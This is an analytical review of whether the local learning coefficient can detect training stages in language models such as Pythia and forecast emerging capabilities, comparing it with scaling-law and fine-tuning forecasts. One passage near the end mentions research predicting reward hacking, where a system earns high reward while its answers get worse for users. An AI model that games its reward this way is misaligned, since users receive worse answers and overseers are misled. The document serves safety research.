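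None of these methods describes in words what a component does. A head's curve can show that it developed like certain other heads, and a cluster is a list of tokens in context. Somebody still has to work out what the heads or tokens have in common.

Researchers have automated parts of this work. Wang and colleagues used a program to match the tokens that each head helps with to known patterns, but they wrote the list of patterns themselves, partly after reading examples. The program matched 98% of the tokens for the bracket-matching head 1:5 but only 23% for a related head in the first layer, so they inspected the rest by hand. They say they still don't fully understand the current-token head, even though the model has only 16 heads. Gordon and colleagues' algorithm finds clusters without anyone looking at a picture, which removes one source of bias. Matching a cluster to a sparse autoencoder's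 feature only partly explains the cluster, because the feature needs an interpretation too.

The reward-model study shows that one can sometimes intervene on a model without interpreting its internals. The researchers didn't have to know how the model represents length or formatting, because the benchmark defined the behaviour they wanted to change. But someone had already identified that bias and built a test for it. When an unexpected side effect appeared, the researchers had to form a hypothesis about refusals, search for phrases such as "I cannot help", and retrain the model to test the hypothesis.

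An ability that nobody has anticipated has no benchmark to use as a target. A developer who calculated susceptibilities at successive checkpoints could at best get a list of texts that the model had started to respond to differently, and would have to read them to decide what to test.

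## Does the measurement work in large models?

Hoogland and colleagues found their five stages in a language model with 3.36 million parameters. Urdshals and colleagues have since estimated the LLC of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, about two thousand times as many. Ji and colleagues' review of earlier work mentions only one larger network, a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Wang, Donoway and Murfet calculated susceptibilities for that model at a single checkpoint, not an LLC curve. All of these models are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so a small parameter change can reroute a token and make the loss jump. Such jumps would violate the theory's assumption that the loss is smooth.

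The sampler can produce a number for a model of this size. For the fourth premise to hold, that number must also reflect the network's degeneracy, and its curve over training must still show stages that match changes in the model.

### What an estimate costs

An SGLD step takes about as much computation as a training step on the same amount of text, because both compute the loss and its gradient. Urdshals and colleagues used batches of 32 texts with 2,048 tokens each, or 65,536 tokens per step, and ran four chains for each estimate. Each chain ran for 200 steps for models below 1 billion parameters and 100 steps for the rest. An estimate for Pythia-6.9B therefore used 4 × 100 × 65,536 tokens, or about 26 million, and took roughly 3.5 hours on one H200, a high-end graphics processor.

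Most public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 training steps (2.1 billion tokens) apart. The table shows the compute needed to estimate the LLC at each checkpoint, for three chain lengths.

| Steps per chain | Tokens per estimate | Share of the 300-billion-token run | Cost of an estimate every 1,000 steps, relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 million | 0.009% | 1.25% |
| 200 | 52 million | 0.02% | 2.5% |
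| 50,000 | 13 billion | 4.4% | 625% |

The last row uses the chain length with which Furman and Lau matched the exact values in deep linear networks of 100 million parameters. Urdshals and colleagues may need far fewer steps, because their sampler adapts the step size to each parameter. *From Global to Local* (2025) benchmarked samplers on deep linear networks, and adaptive samplers of this kind gave the best LLC estimates in networks with about 10 million parameters. But this doesn't show that 100 steps are enough in a language model with several billion. If they are, a developer could easily compute the whole-model curve, and could halve the noise by running four times as many chains, for about 5% of the training compute.

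Pythia-1B has 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs). Estimating the coefficient separately for each one every 1,000 training steps would take up to 1.8 times as much compute as training the model. The developer also has to do more trial runs for every new model size to find settings that work. Urdshals and colleagues lowered the step size from 0.001 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.000003 for the largest one they measured.

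### Checking the estimate against compression

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so Urdshals and colleagues checked LLC estimates indirectly. By the argument about message length, a network with a higher LLC should need more bits per parameter, and compression should damage it more. They tested this on Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared to have become unstable.

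Their main test was quantization, which rounds every parameter to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each checkpoint they found the smallest number of intervals, n_q, that kept the rise in loss to at most 0.5 nats. This critical n_q increased with the estimated LLC, and the relationship was close to linear for a large part of training (R² ≥ 0.98 in every model).

The 98% applies only to the stretch of training they chose for each fit. They also dropped step 90,000 for the 14-million- and 70-million-parameter models because the quantization procedure failed there. With a cruder version of quantization, which sets the range of allowed values by the largest parameter instead of choosing the range that gives the lowest loss, the critical n_q still rose with the LLC, but the linear fits were worse.

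Other ways of damaging the models gave more mixed results.

| Method | What it does | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Factorization | Replaces some weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Higher LLC mostly meant less tolerance, but the curve for Pythia-6.9B levelled off late in training |
| Relative noise | Adds random noise in proportion to each parameter | Higher LLC mostly meant less tolerance |
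| Absolute noise | Adds noise of the same size to every parameter | No simple pattern, probably because the parameters themselves change size during training |
| Pruning | Removes random attention heads, then retrains briefly | Loss curves too uneven to compare |

Urdshals and colleagues regard the quantization result as an independent check on the estimator. It is good evidence that the estimates aren't arbitrary, since a broken sampler would be unlikely to rank the checkpoints in the same order as quantization does. However, both the LLC estimates and the critical n_q rise throughout most of training, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting n_q against the training step gives much the same curves as plotting it against the LLC. Any quantity that rises steadily during training, including minus the loss, would have passed a similar test.

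Both measurements also depend on how much the loss increases when the parameters change. Quantization shifts all of them a little, and the sampler shifts them at random. A network with steep curvature would have a high LLC estimate and be hard to quantize, whether or not it was degenerate in the sense of singular learning theory. A harder test would compare the ten PolyPythias runs at each model size. If runs with a higher LLC at the same training step and loss were also harder to quantize, neither training time nor loss could explain the correlation.

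The size of the effect doesn't fit the theory either. The message-length argument implies that a network needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter. With ε = 0.5, the logarithm is 1, so raising the LLC of Pythia-6.9B by 100 should add about 0.00000001 bits per parameter, far too little for a quantization test to detect. Either the true LLC rises by far more than the estimate, or the straight line has another cause. The formula is also meant for small ε, and 0.5 nats is a large loss. Urdshals and colleagues consider the size of their estimates a serious problem, because the values are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. They also don't fully understand how the inverse temperature affects the result, so they compare only checkpoints of the same model under the same settings.

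### How far the samples move

The low values make more sense given that the sampled models have lost much of what the checkpoint had learned. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled models' loss is on average 3.3 nats higher than the checkpoint's, and an estimate of 200 means it is 6.7 nats higher. For comparison, a model that guesses at random among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats.

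Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on Pythia-1B at four checkpoints, both on the whole model and on five single components. They compared each parameter's movement to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix.

| Settings | Typical movement, relative to the size of the weights | Loss of the sampled whole model at the last checkpoint (1.38 without sampling) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak localization, nβ = 1.77 | 4.8 times | 10.56 |
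| Standard localization (γ = 100), nβ = 636, small steps | 3.0 times | 0.81 |
| Standard localization (γ = 100), nβ = 636, larger steps | 6.9 times | 3.42 |
| Very strong localization (γ = 1,000,000) | 0.08 times | 1.41 |

The table shows the loss for predicting closing brackets, the task studied. With the first settings, the sampled model did about as badly as random guessing. Removing the loss from the sampler, so that it moved purely at random, made the result only slightly worse (11.59), so the loss had hardly influenced where the samples went.

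With standard localization and small steps, the sampler instead found parameters that predict the brackets in this small set of strings better than the checkpoint does, so the loss fell below its starting value and the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases. This can happen whenever a checkpoint isn't a minimum, and even the checkpoint at the end of training isn't a minimum for this narrow task. With the larger steps, the chains for the whole model and for MLPs diverged.

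Stronger localization keeps the samples close to the checkpoint, but Ji and colleagues calculate that γ would have to be about 700,000 to limit the movement to 5% of the typical weight. At that strength, the localization term outweighs the loss, and the samples follow the same distribution whatever the shape of the loss. Ji and colleagues conclude that tuning the sampler can't solve this, and that researchers should instead define a region around the checkpoint and discard samples outside it. Their region allows the loss to change by at most 0.1 nats and also limits changes in accuracy and predicted probabilities.

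They didn't test Urdshals and colleagues' settings, a γ of 300 with the adaptive sampler. The arithmetic above suggests that those samples would also fall outside the region, since an excess loss of 3.3 nats is more than thirty times the limit.

If the sampled models are always close to random guessing, the LLC estimate adds little to the loss as a way to monitor training. The sampled models' average loss is then nearly the same at every checkpoint, and the estimate is just a constant minus the checkpoint's own loss. Across all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between their whole-model SGLD estimate and the negative of the loss. The relationship weakened somewhat after step 2,000, where assuming a constant sampled loss accounted for only 18% of the variation in the estimate on one version of the task and 49% on another. The estimate was therefore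 not simply the negative of the loss, but it added little over the whole run. The same thing had happened in three stages of the small transformers.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

We can test whether the LLC reflects what a component does only if we know the component's function from some other source. Ji and colleagues therefore chose a task with a known algorithm. The model reads a string of nested brackets of four types, such as "( [ ] {", and must supply the right closing bracket at certain positions. A program can solve this with a stack, a list where it adds each opening bracket and removes the latest one whenever a bracket closes.

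By the end of training, Pythia-1B gave the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

They identified the circuit by intervening on the model, without using LLC estimates. They removed each component in turn, then restored components one by one to a stripped-down model until it recovered 80% of the original preference for the correct bracket. Together with other tests, this identified 26 components, which encode the current token, track the open brackets, look up which type is needed, convert it to a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. To check the result, they deleted the part of the model's internal activity that represents the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random parts of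 the same size left it between 58% and 63%.

They then compared the causal effect of each of the 144 components with its LLC estimate. The causal effect is how much the model's predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. The LLC estimates came from a slower sampler that moved the weights by only about a tenth of their typical size. At the last checkpoint, the two rankings of the components were broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation).

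On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among the attention heads alone it was slightly negative. This may be partly because the natural text had only 177 closing brackets to test, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and because the researchers hadn't established which circuit the model uses there. The choice of units also made a large difference. When they moved every parameter by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to the typical weight, the correlations were 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The small number of brackets can't fully explain the low correlation, because the 0.56 comes from the same 177. The exact LLC doesn't depend on the units, so a comparison this sensitive to them tests the estimator's settings as much as the theory.

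### Does a component's estimate change when its role changes?

An indicator has to track changes during training, which is a stricter requirement than ranking the components of a finished model. Ji and colleagues used the Fisher information of every component at every checkpoint to calculate the Fisher trace, which is the sum of a component's curvatures, and the LLC estimate given by the quadratic formula. When nβ/γ is high (they used 1,000,000), this estimate is roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves noticeably. A third measure, the gain Fisher, describes how quickly the predictions change when a component's output becomes slightly stronger or weaker.

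The table shows how well changes in each measure from one checkpoint to the next matched changes in causal effect. The figures are medians over the 144 components, adjusted for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. For the count and the gain Fisher, the researchers also adjusted for the Fisher trace.

| Measure | Correlation with the component's own causal effect | Correlation with the median causal effect of all components |
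|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of curved directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace followed the model's general trend almost as well as it followed the component, so it can show that Pythia-1B as a whole is changing but doesn't reliably show which part is. The gain Fisher is specific to the component, which is unsurprising because slightly weakening a component's output is a small version of removing it.

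The count is specific and comes closest to what the LLC is meant to measure. But it worked mainly for components outside the circuit, where the correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.09 for the 26 components in the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly in directions that the count already includes. Each direction adds at most 1/2 to the estimate, so further strengthening barely raises it. If this is generally true, an LLC-like count is least informative about the components that perform the task one wants to monitor.

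A component's curvature can change because other parts of the model changed. In Pythia-1B, the Fisher trace of a typical component fell by a factor of about nine during training, then rose again late. To find the cause of the late rise, the researchers built hybrid models that combined weights from two checkpoints. Changes in earlier layers, which alter the component's input, accounted for essentially all of the rise. The component's own changes would typically have lowered its trace slightly.

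Measuring components one at a time also misses their joint effects. At step 32,000, removing all eight attention heads in the first layer reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the reductions from removing each head separately added up to only 0.08. The remaining heads evidently compensate when one is missing. During training, the sum of the heads' Fisher traces followed the sum of the separate effects but showed no relation to the effect of removing the whole group. A developer could estimate the LLC of the whole group, but would first have to know which heads to group.

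### Does the estimate add anything to curvature?

Close to the checkpoint, sampling the LLC adds almost nothing to what the Fisher information already provides. When Ji and colleagues moved the weights by about 10% of their typical size, the Fisher information alone typically predicted the rise in loss to within 0.7%. At 40%, the error was about 10%. Sampling was also unnecessary for ranking the components, since the LLC estimates from the slower sampler put them in nearly the same order as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997.

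The count of curved directions is more informative than the trace, but it also depends only on the Fisher information. It is half of what David MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters in 1992. In Pythia-1B, the count and the trace behave differently even though both are computed from the same curvatures. The disagreement between the LLC and the Hessian trace in the small regression transformer therefore isn't evidence that the LLC measures anything beyond curvature.

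The estimate for Pythia-1B also does not settle as the settings become finer. Making them ten times finer multiplied the estimate by about four at the finest settings examined in detail, and by more beyond that. In the two-parameter example given earlier, by contrast, the estimate approached the exact LLC of 1. Pythia-1B has directions of every degree of curvature, with no gap between those that matter and those that don't, so there is no natural setting at which to say the estimate has reached the LLC.

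Farther from the checkpoint, the loss departs from what curvature predicts. The leading correction grows with the fourth power of the distance, and components with a larger correction had larger estimates from ordinary SGLD over the course of training (correlation 0.50). But the correction rose and fell in most components at the same time, and if anything it was lower when a component had a larger causal effect. SGLD therefore detects an effect that the Fisher information misses, but this effect doesn't show what a component does.

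The theory did better with pairs of components. Ji and colleagues derived a measure of how changing one component alters the model's response to another, which the Fisher information can't capture. This measure correlated with the effect of removing both components together, at 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs. The relationship is weak but recurred in three new sets of strings.

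All of this concerns one model and one artificial task. The exact LLC can still differ between losses that have the same curvature at their minimum, such as w⁴ and w⁶. But the case for using the LLC in large models depends on what researchers can estimate. In the only billion-parameter model where they have separated out curvature's contribution, it accounted for nearly all of the estimate close to the checkpoint.

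### Are there still stages?

Urdshals and colleagues plot the estimated LLC against the training step for each Pythia model. The estimate rises smoothly in the models with 160 million parameters or more. The curves of the three smallest models are less regular. The researchers suspect that unstable training caused a very large estimate for the 14-million-parameter model at step 90,000. Detecting such instability would be useful to a developer, but it isn't a sign of a new ability.

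Large models may still have stages despite the smooth curves, because the measurements begin at step 2,000 and much had probably happened by then. Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning appear between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their own models, which would correspond to Pythia's steps 1,200 to 2,400. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models start giving non-random answers at around step 1,000. The boundaries that are easiest to match with a known change could therefore lie before the curve starts. The study was also not meant to find stages, and it didn't compare the curves with any measure of ability.

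Ji and colleagues covered the early checkpoints but didn't divide the curves into stages. Their task is also a poor test of abrupt change, because Pythia-1B learns bracket matching gradually and never fully masters it. Their closest test compares the components' SGLD estimates with one internal variable, the distance back to the most recent unclosed bracket. One can read this distance from the model's second layer much more accurately at step 2,000 than before training. Over the whole run, the estimates tended to be higher when the variable was easier to read, with a correlation of 0.46 after adjustments. Between consecutive checkpoints, however, the correlation was 0.02, so the estimates couldn't be used to tell when the variable was forming.

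Neither study reports a whole-model LLC curve with plateaus that match the arrival of abilities. More sampling on the public checkpoints would help only a little, because identifying a plateau requires estimates at that point and on both sides of it, and the only public checkpoint between steps 1,200 and 2,400 is at step 2,000. To test whether a billion-parameter model has a boundary where its induction circuit forms, researchers would have to train a new model, or at least repeat the first few thousand steps, and save checkpoints much more often.

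## Can a detected stage tell which capability follows?

If a developer saves enough checkpoints of a billion-parameter model and finds a clear boundary in its LLC curve, they then have to decide which abilities to test for.

### What a forecast has to contain

A capability forecast consists of an ability, the score that counts as having it, a period of training and a probability. The forecaster must set all four before anyone knows the result. For example, a developer might write at step 15,000 that the model has an 80% chance of first getting half of all two-digit multiplications right between steps 20,000 and 25,000. Anyone can check this at step 25,000. With enough such forecasts, one can also check whether events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time.

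Labelling a stage afterwards is much easier than predicting which capability will follow it. Hoogland and colleagues describe LM4 in their small language model as the stage in which induction heads form. The description is fair, but they wrote it after seeing the result, so they did not risk being wrong as they would have with a forecast.

A forecast also has to be more accurate than one that ignores the model's internals. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found that five Pythia runs all became good at copying repeated text at about 2.1 billion tokens, to within the spacing of the public checkpoints. Anyone who had seen one of these runs could have forecast the others from the token count alone.

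Nobody seems to have used the LLC to forecast which capability will follow a detected stage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the evidence "largely retrospective", because researchers detected the transitions and matched them to known events after training. According to this review, nearly all other internal warning signs have the same weakness.

The review's clearest example of real forecasting is a 2023 attempt by Stella Biderman and others to predict which passages of the training text a large model would be able to recite, using smaller models and early checkpoints of the same run. They argued that missing a memorized passage matters more than raising a false alarm, which only wastes a cheap trial run. False alarms matter more when each one pauses a large training run, because that is expensive.

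### A forecast from half of a circuit

Howe also ran a test that comes close to this standard, although it does not use the LLC. Howe forecast induction from the first half of the induction circuit, the head that attends to the previous token. The test used 30 two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language with repeated passages, and only the random seed differed between them. A model counted as capable of induction once repetition lowered its loss by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row.

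The models reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token score had crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and models that crossed it sooner nearly always acquired the ability sooner (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ranked the models equally well, but the loss crossed it a median of only 50 steps ahead, when the jump was already under way.

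Howe used half the runs to set a forecast window about 300 steps wide, and the event fell within the window in all 15 other runs. A forecast that ignored the precursor would have needed a window of up to 1,750 steps. Howe then fixed the rule in a public repository and trained 20 new models. The forecast was right for all ten models with a wider architecture and for nine of the ten that learned a different language.

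To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn induction, either because their text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token helps with something other than copying. This time the alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn induction, because they had formed a previous-token head for this other use. These false alarms disappeared when Howe required both the head and an early improvement in copying.

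Any learning that depends on precise parameter values can raise the LLC, so an alarm based on it would need a similar trap test.

The timing rule was fragile, since halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the signal and the ability. Howe replaced the fixed window with a proportional one, in which the ability appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the signal. The new rule was right for all five new models. But for a signal at step 5,500, its window is about 1,400 steps wide, which is most of the spread of the original 30 runs.

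The previous-token head also came first in Pythia and in two generations of OLMo, another public model family, so the order is not limited to Howe's small models. The forecasts cover only one ability in two-layer transformers. A single author made them, and no third party registered them.

### From a stage to an ability

Howe knew in advance which head to watch, but the LLC doesn't require that knowledge. The argument for using it is that a new ability needs new structure, which usually changes the degeneracy and therefore the LLC. On this argument, measurements on single components and single kinds of data can then narrow down what the structure does.

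However, a new ability may need very little new structure. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting and multiplication, and examined the last checkpoint before each model could do each task. In a model with 1.8 million parameters, that checkpoint almost never reversed a list of five numbers correctly. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity picked the right token 73% of the time, so much of the information was apparently present before the model could use it. But part of that accuracy came from the classifier itself, which scored well on some tasks even with an untrained model.

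Developers can also bring out an ability after the main training run. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took language models that answered benchmark questions at chance level and briefly trained them further on examples of the task (fine-tuning). Some then did clearly better, sometimes after a few hundred examples. The LLC curve of the original run could not show when this ability would appear. Later training might also combine skills that formed at different times, such as writing code and following instructions, and the combination would not belong to any one stage.

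The LLC also doesn't reliably track changes in a model's internal structure. The beginnings of the induction circuit in LM2 showed up only in composition scores. The direction of a change in the LLC doesn't identify the ability either, since the LLC fell both as networks learned to generalize in the grokking experiments and as the regression model got worse at handling large inputs.

Refined LLCs and susceptibilities can point to a particular head or kind of text, such as code, but a model that responds more strongly to code could be learning either to close brackets or to find security flaws.

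### Two kinds of arithmetic, one decline

The whole-model curve is especially hard to read when several abilities develop at once. One experiment, a course project, tried to separate two of them. It appeared as an online forum post rather than a reviewed paper, and the post reports no repeated runs with different seeds.

The author trained a one-layer transformer to add and multiply modulo 113. Each input contained two numbers and a marker for the operation. For example, the answer to 8 × 23 is 71, because 184 − 113 = 71. Every training set had 16,900 problems, but the share of additions varied from 30% to 70%. The author expected the model to grok the two operations at different times, and each operation to produce its own stage in the LLC curve.

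The models grokked the two operations at different times. When the training mix was uneven, they generalized much sooner on the more common operation, as measured on separate held-out problems for each. There are 12,769 possible problems of each kind, so a training set with 70% additions could contain 93% of all additions but only 40% of all multiplications.

The LLC curve rose quickly while the model memorized the training problems, then fell once as the model learned to generalize on both operations. It did not show a separate stage for each operation. The fall began earlier when the mix was more uneven, which fits the model learning the more common operation faster. But the curve had a similar shape for every mix. From the curve, an observer could have told that the model was generalizing, but not which operation it had learned or that there were two operations.

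This negative result is not conclusive. The training loss had large spikes, which the author could not remove by changing the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the normalization. The author also smoothed the curves with a rolling average, which can merge two falls close together, and notes that the estimates were very sensitive to the sampler's settings. A natural next step would be to estimate the LLC separately on additions and on multiplications, as Wang and colleagues did for code and ordinary text.

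Billa's eight tasks were learned even closer together. At the middle level of difficulty, the smallest model, with 405,000 parameters, learned the five easier tasks between steps 400 and 1,100, and addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication between steps 5,700 and 6,900. Billa found no distinct event in the LLC before any of the harder tasks. The shape of the LLC curve is unclear, because the paper describes it in one place as peaking around step 400 and then declining, and in another as rising together with accuracy on modular arithmetic.

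Billa concludes that a different measure, RankMe, is the only reliable precursor. RankMe estimates how many dimensions a model's internal activity effectively uses, and it reached a low point before the models learned each of the hard tasks. But it reached that low point within roughly the first 1,000 steps for every task, and the models took thousands of steps to learn the hard ones, so this order was almost guaranteed. An LLC peak at step 400 would also have come before the models learned the hard tasks. RankMe also fell and recovered on a logical deduction task in Pythia-410M, though the model never got more than 28% of the answers right.

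### Forecasts that the LLC has to beat

Developers can already forecast many benchmark scores without looking inside a model. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and found that a simple formula describes their accuracy on twelve benchmarks:

−log Q = A / C^α.

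Here Q is the accuracy, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Q is rescaled so that guessing scores zero. If a model gets 50% right and α is 0.2, training with 6.7 times as much compute multiplies −log Q by 0.68, which raises the accuracy to 62%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, with errors of 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) and 5.6 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The average error relative to the accuracy was 4.7%, although the paper also gives 2.0% for what appears to be the same kind of test. Predicting the loss first and then the accuracy from the loss was less accurate, with average errors of over 6%.

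The formula predicts how much an existing ability will improve, not when a new one will appear. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to results at least 5 points above chance, because lower ones were too noisy, and they give no prediction intervals. Compute alone is not enough, since models they trained only on general web text performed at chance on code and mathematics.

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast abilities that current models lack. They describe a model's performance as flat until its loss L falls to a turning point E, and as a straight line after that:

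performance = b + s · max(E − L, 0).

Fine-tuning moves the turning point to a higher loss, so weaker models can do the task. The loss at the turning point, E, rises with the number of fine-tuning examples, D, according to E = k (log D)^a + c. Researchers can measure E for several values of D and extrapolate down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Suppose that a is 1 and that the turning point is at a loss of 2.3 nats with 6,400 examples, 2.2 with 1,600 and 2.1 with 400. Each time D shrinks by a factor of four, E falls by 0.1. Extending this trend to a prompt with six examples gives an E of about 1.8. The forecast is that future models will begin to do the task without fine-tuning once their loss falls below 1.8 nats. Developers can estimate fairly well how much compute it takes to reach that loss.

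On four benchmarks, the method predicted the turning point to within 0.1 nats. In the best cases, the predictions used models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. This test, too, was partly retrospective, because larger models were already known to have these abilities.

Later work addresses harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2025 method that estimates rare failures, such as help with dangerous chemistry, across up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers tested. It also describes a 2026 model that predicts reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward while its answers get worse for users. The model uses training diagnostics such as the diversity of the system's outputs. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, it assigns the higher risk to the first 82% of the time.

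| Method | Ability and threshold | When it should appear | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute formula, Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy on a chosen benchmark | At a given amount of compute | Not given |
| Fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues | First results above chance on a chosen benchmark | At a given loss | Probability distribution |
| Previous-token head, Howe | A gain of 2 nats from repetition | Within a 300-step window | 90% interval |
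| Boundary in the LLC curve | Not specified | Not specified | Not given |

All three forecasting methods require somebody to choose the ability in advance, whereas the LLC does not.

### Is there a jump to forecast?

How much an internal signal can add depends partly on how developers score the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing scores create the jumps in measured ability. Suppose an answer has five tokens and all of them must be right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. A developer who tracks the probability of each token sees steady progress and can extend the curve without measuring the model's internals.

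Billa's results partly agree with this. The log-probability of the right answer passed the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. At that point, accuracy was usually between 0 and 15%, so Billa does not count the model as having the ability yet. Log-probability, which rises more smoothly than accuracy, is a poor way to define success but is still useful as a warning.

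Snell and colleagues reply that some jumps remain even with a smoother score. On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the probability of the right answer also rose suddenly as models got better. They add that the score people care about may be all-or-nothing. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run.

The answer to this dispute probably depends on the task. Where a smoother score improves steadily, it gives warning with less compute than the LLC. But such a warning isn't always available. In Howe's experiment, the models got slightly better at copying before the jump, but this early improvement was unrelated to when the jump came (the correlation was −0.03), while the previous-token head predicted the timing well. An internal signal can therefore help predict timing when early behaviour doesn't, at least when researchers know which part of the model to measure.

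### The safety case for monitoring development

Timaeus wants to use such signals to stop dangerous capabilities, values and behaviours from developing. *Announcing Timaeus*, its launch post, argues that phase transitions organize learning, so detecting and understanding them could lead to tools for this purpose. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post about the two small transformers, adds that many of their stages are "hidden" from the loss. On this view, a developer who watches only the loss would miss the moment to intervene.

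*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the wider research agenda.

There is some evidence that internal signs can come early enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites studies in which circuits for recalling facts formed before models learned the facts, and attention patterns that follow grammar formed before a jump in grammatical ability. The review also sets out how a developer could use such a sign:

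1. Choose a quantity to monitor at each checkpoint.
2. Decide in advance which values are acceptable and what to do if the quantity leaves that range.
3. If it does, change the data or the training method, or return to an earlier checkpoint.
4. Test whether the unwanted ability is gone, and whether it comes back during further training.

Researchers have tried individual steps, but nobody has published a system that carries out all four at scale. The LLC suits the first step better than the second, which is setting an acceptable range. To set that range, the developer has to know which values are dangerous, but the same rise in the LLC could come from the model learning grammar or learning to write malicious software.

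A more basic objection is that phase transitions do occur in training, but it is unclear how common they are or whether they are a good target for alignment research. Timaeus calls this the strongest critique it knows of in *Announcing Timaeus*. It replies that the work is a good investment if many of the important structures form in phase transitions, and treats whether they do as an open question.

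The later evidence is mixed. Induction appears suddenly in the Pythia models, but Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually, and benchmark scores in Krajewski and colleagues' study follow smooth curves. A dangerous ability could also build up from many small improvements, none large enough to produce a boundary, so a developer couldn't treat a smooth LLC curve as evidence that no such ability was forming.
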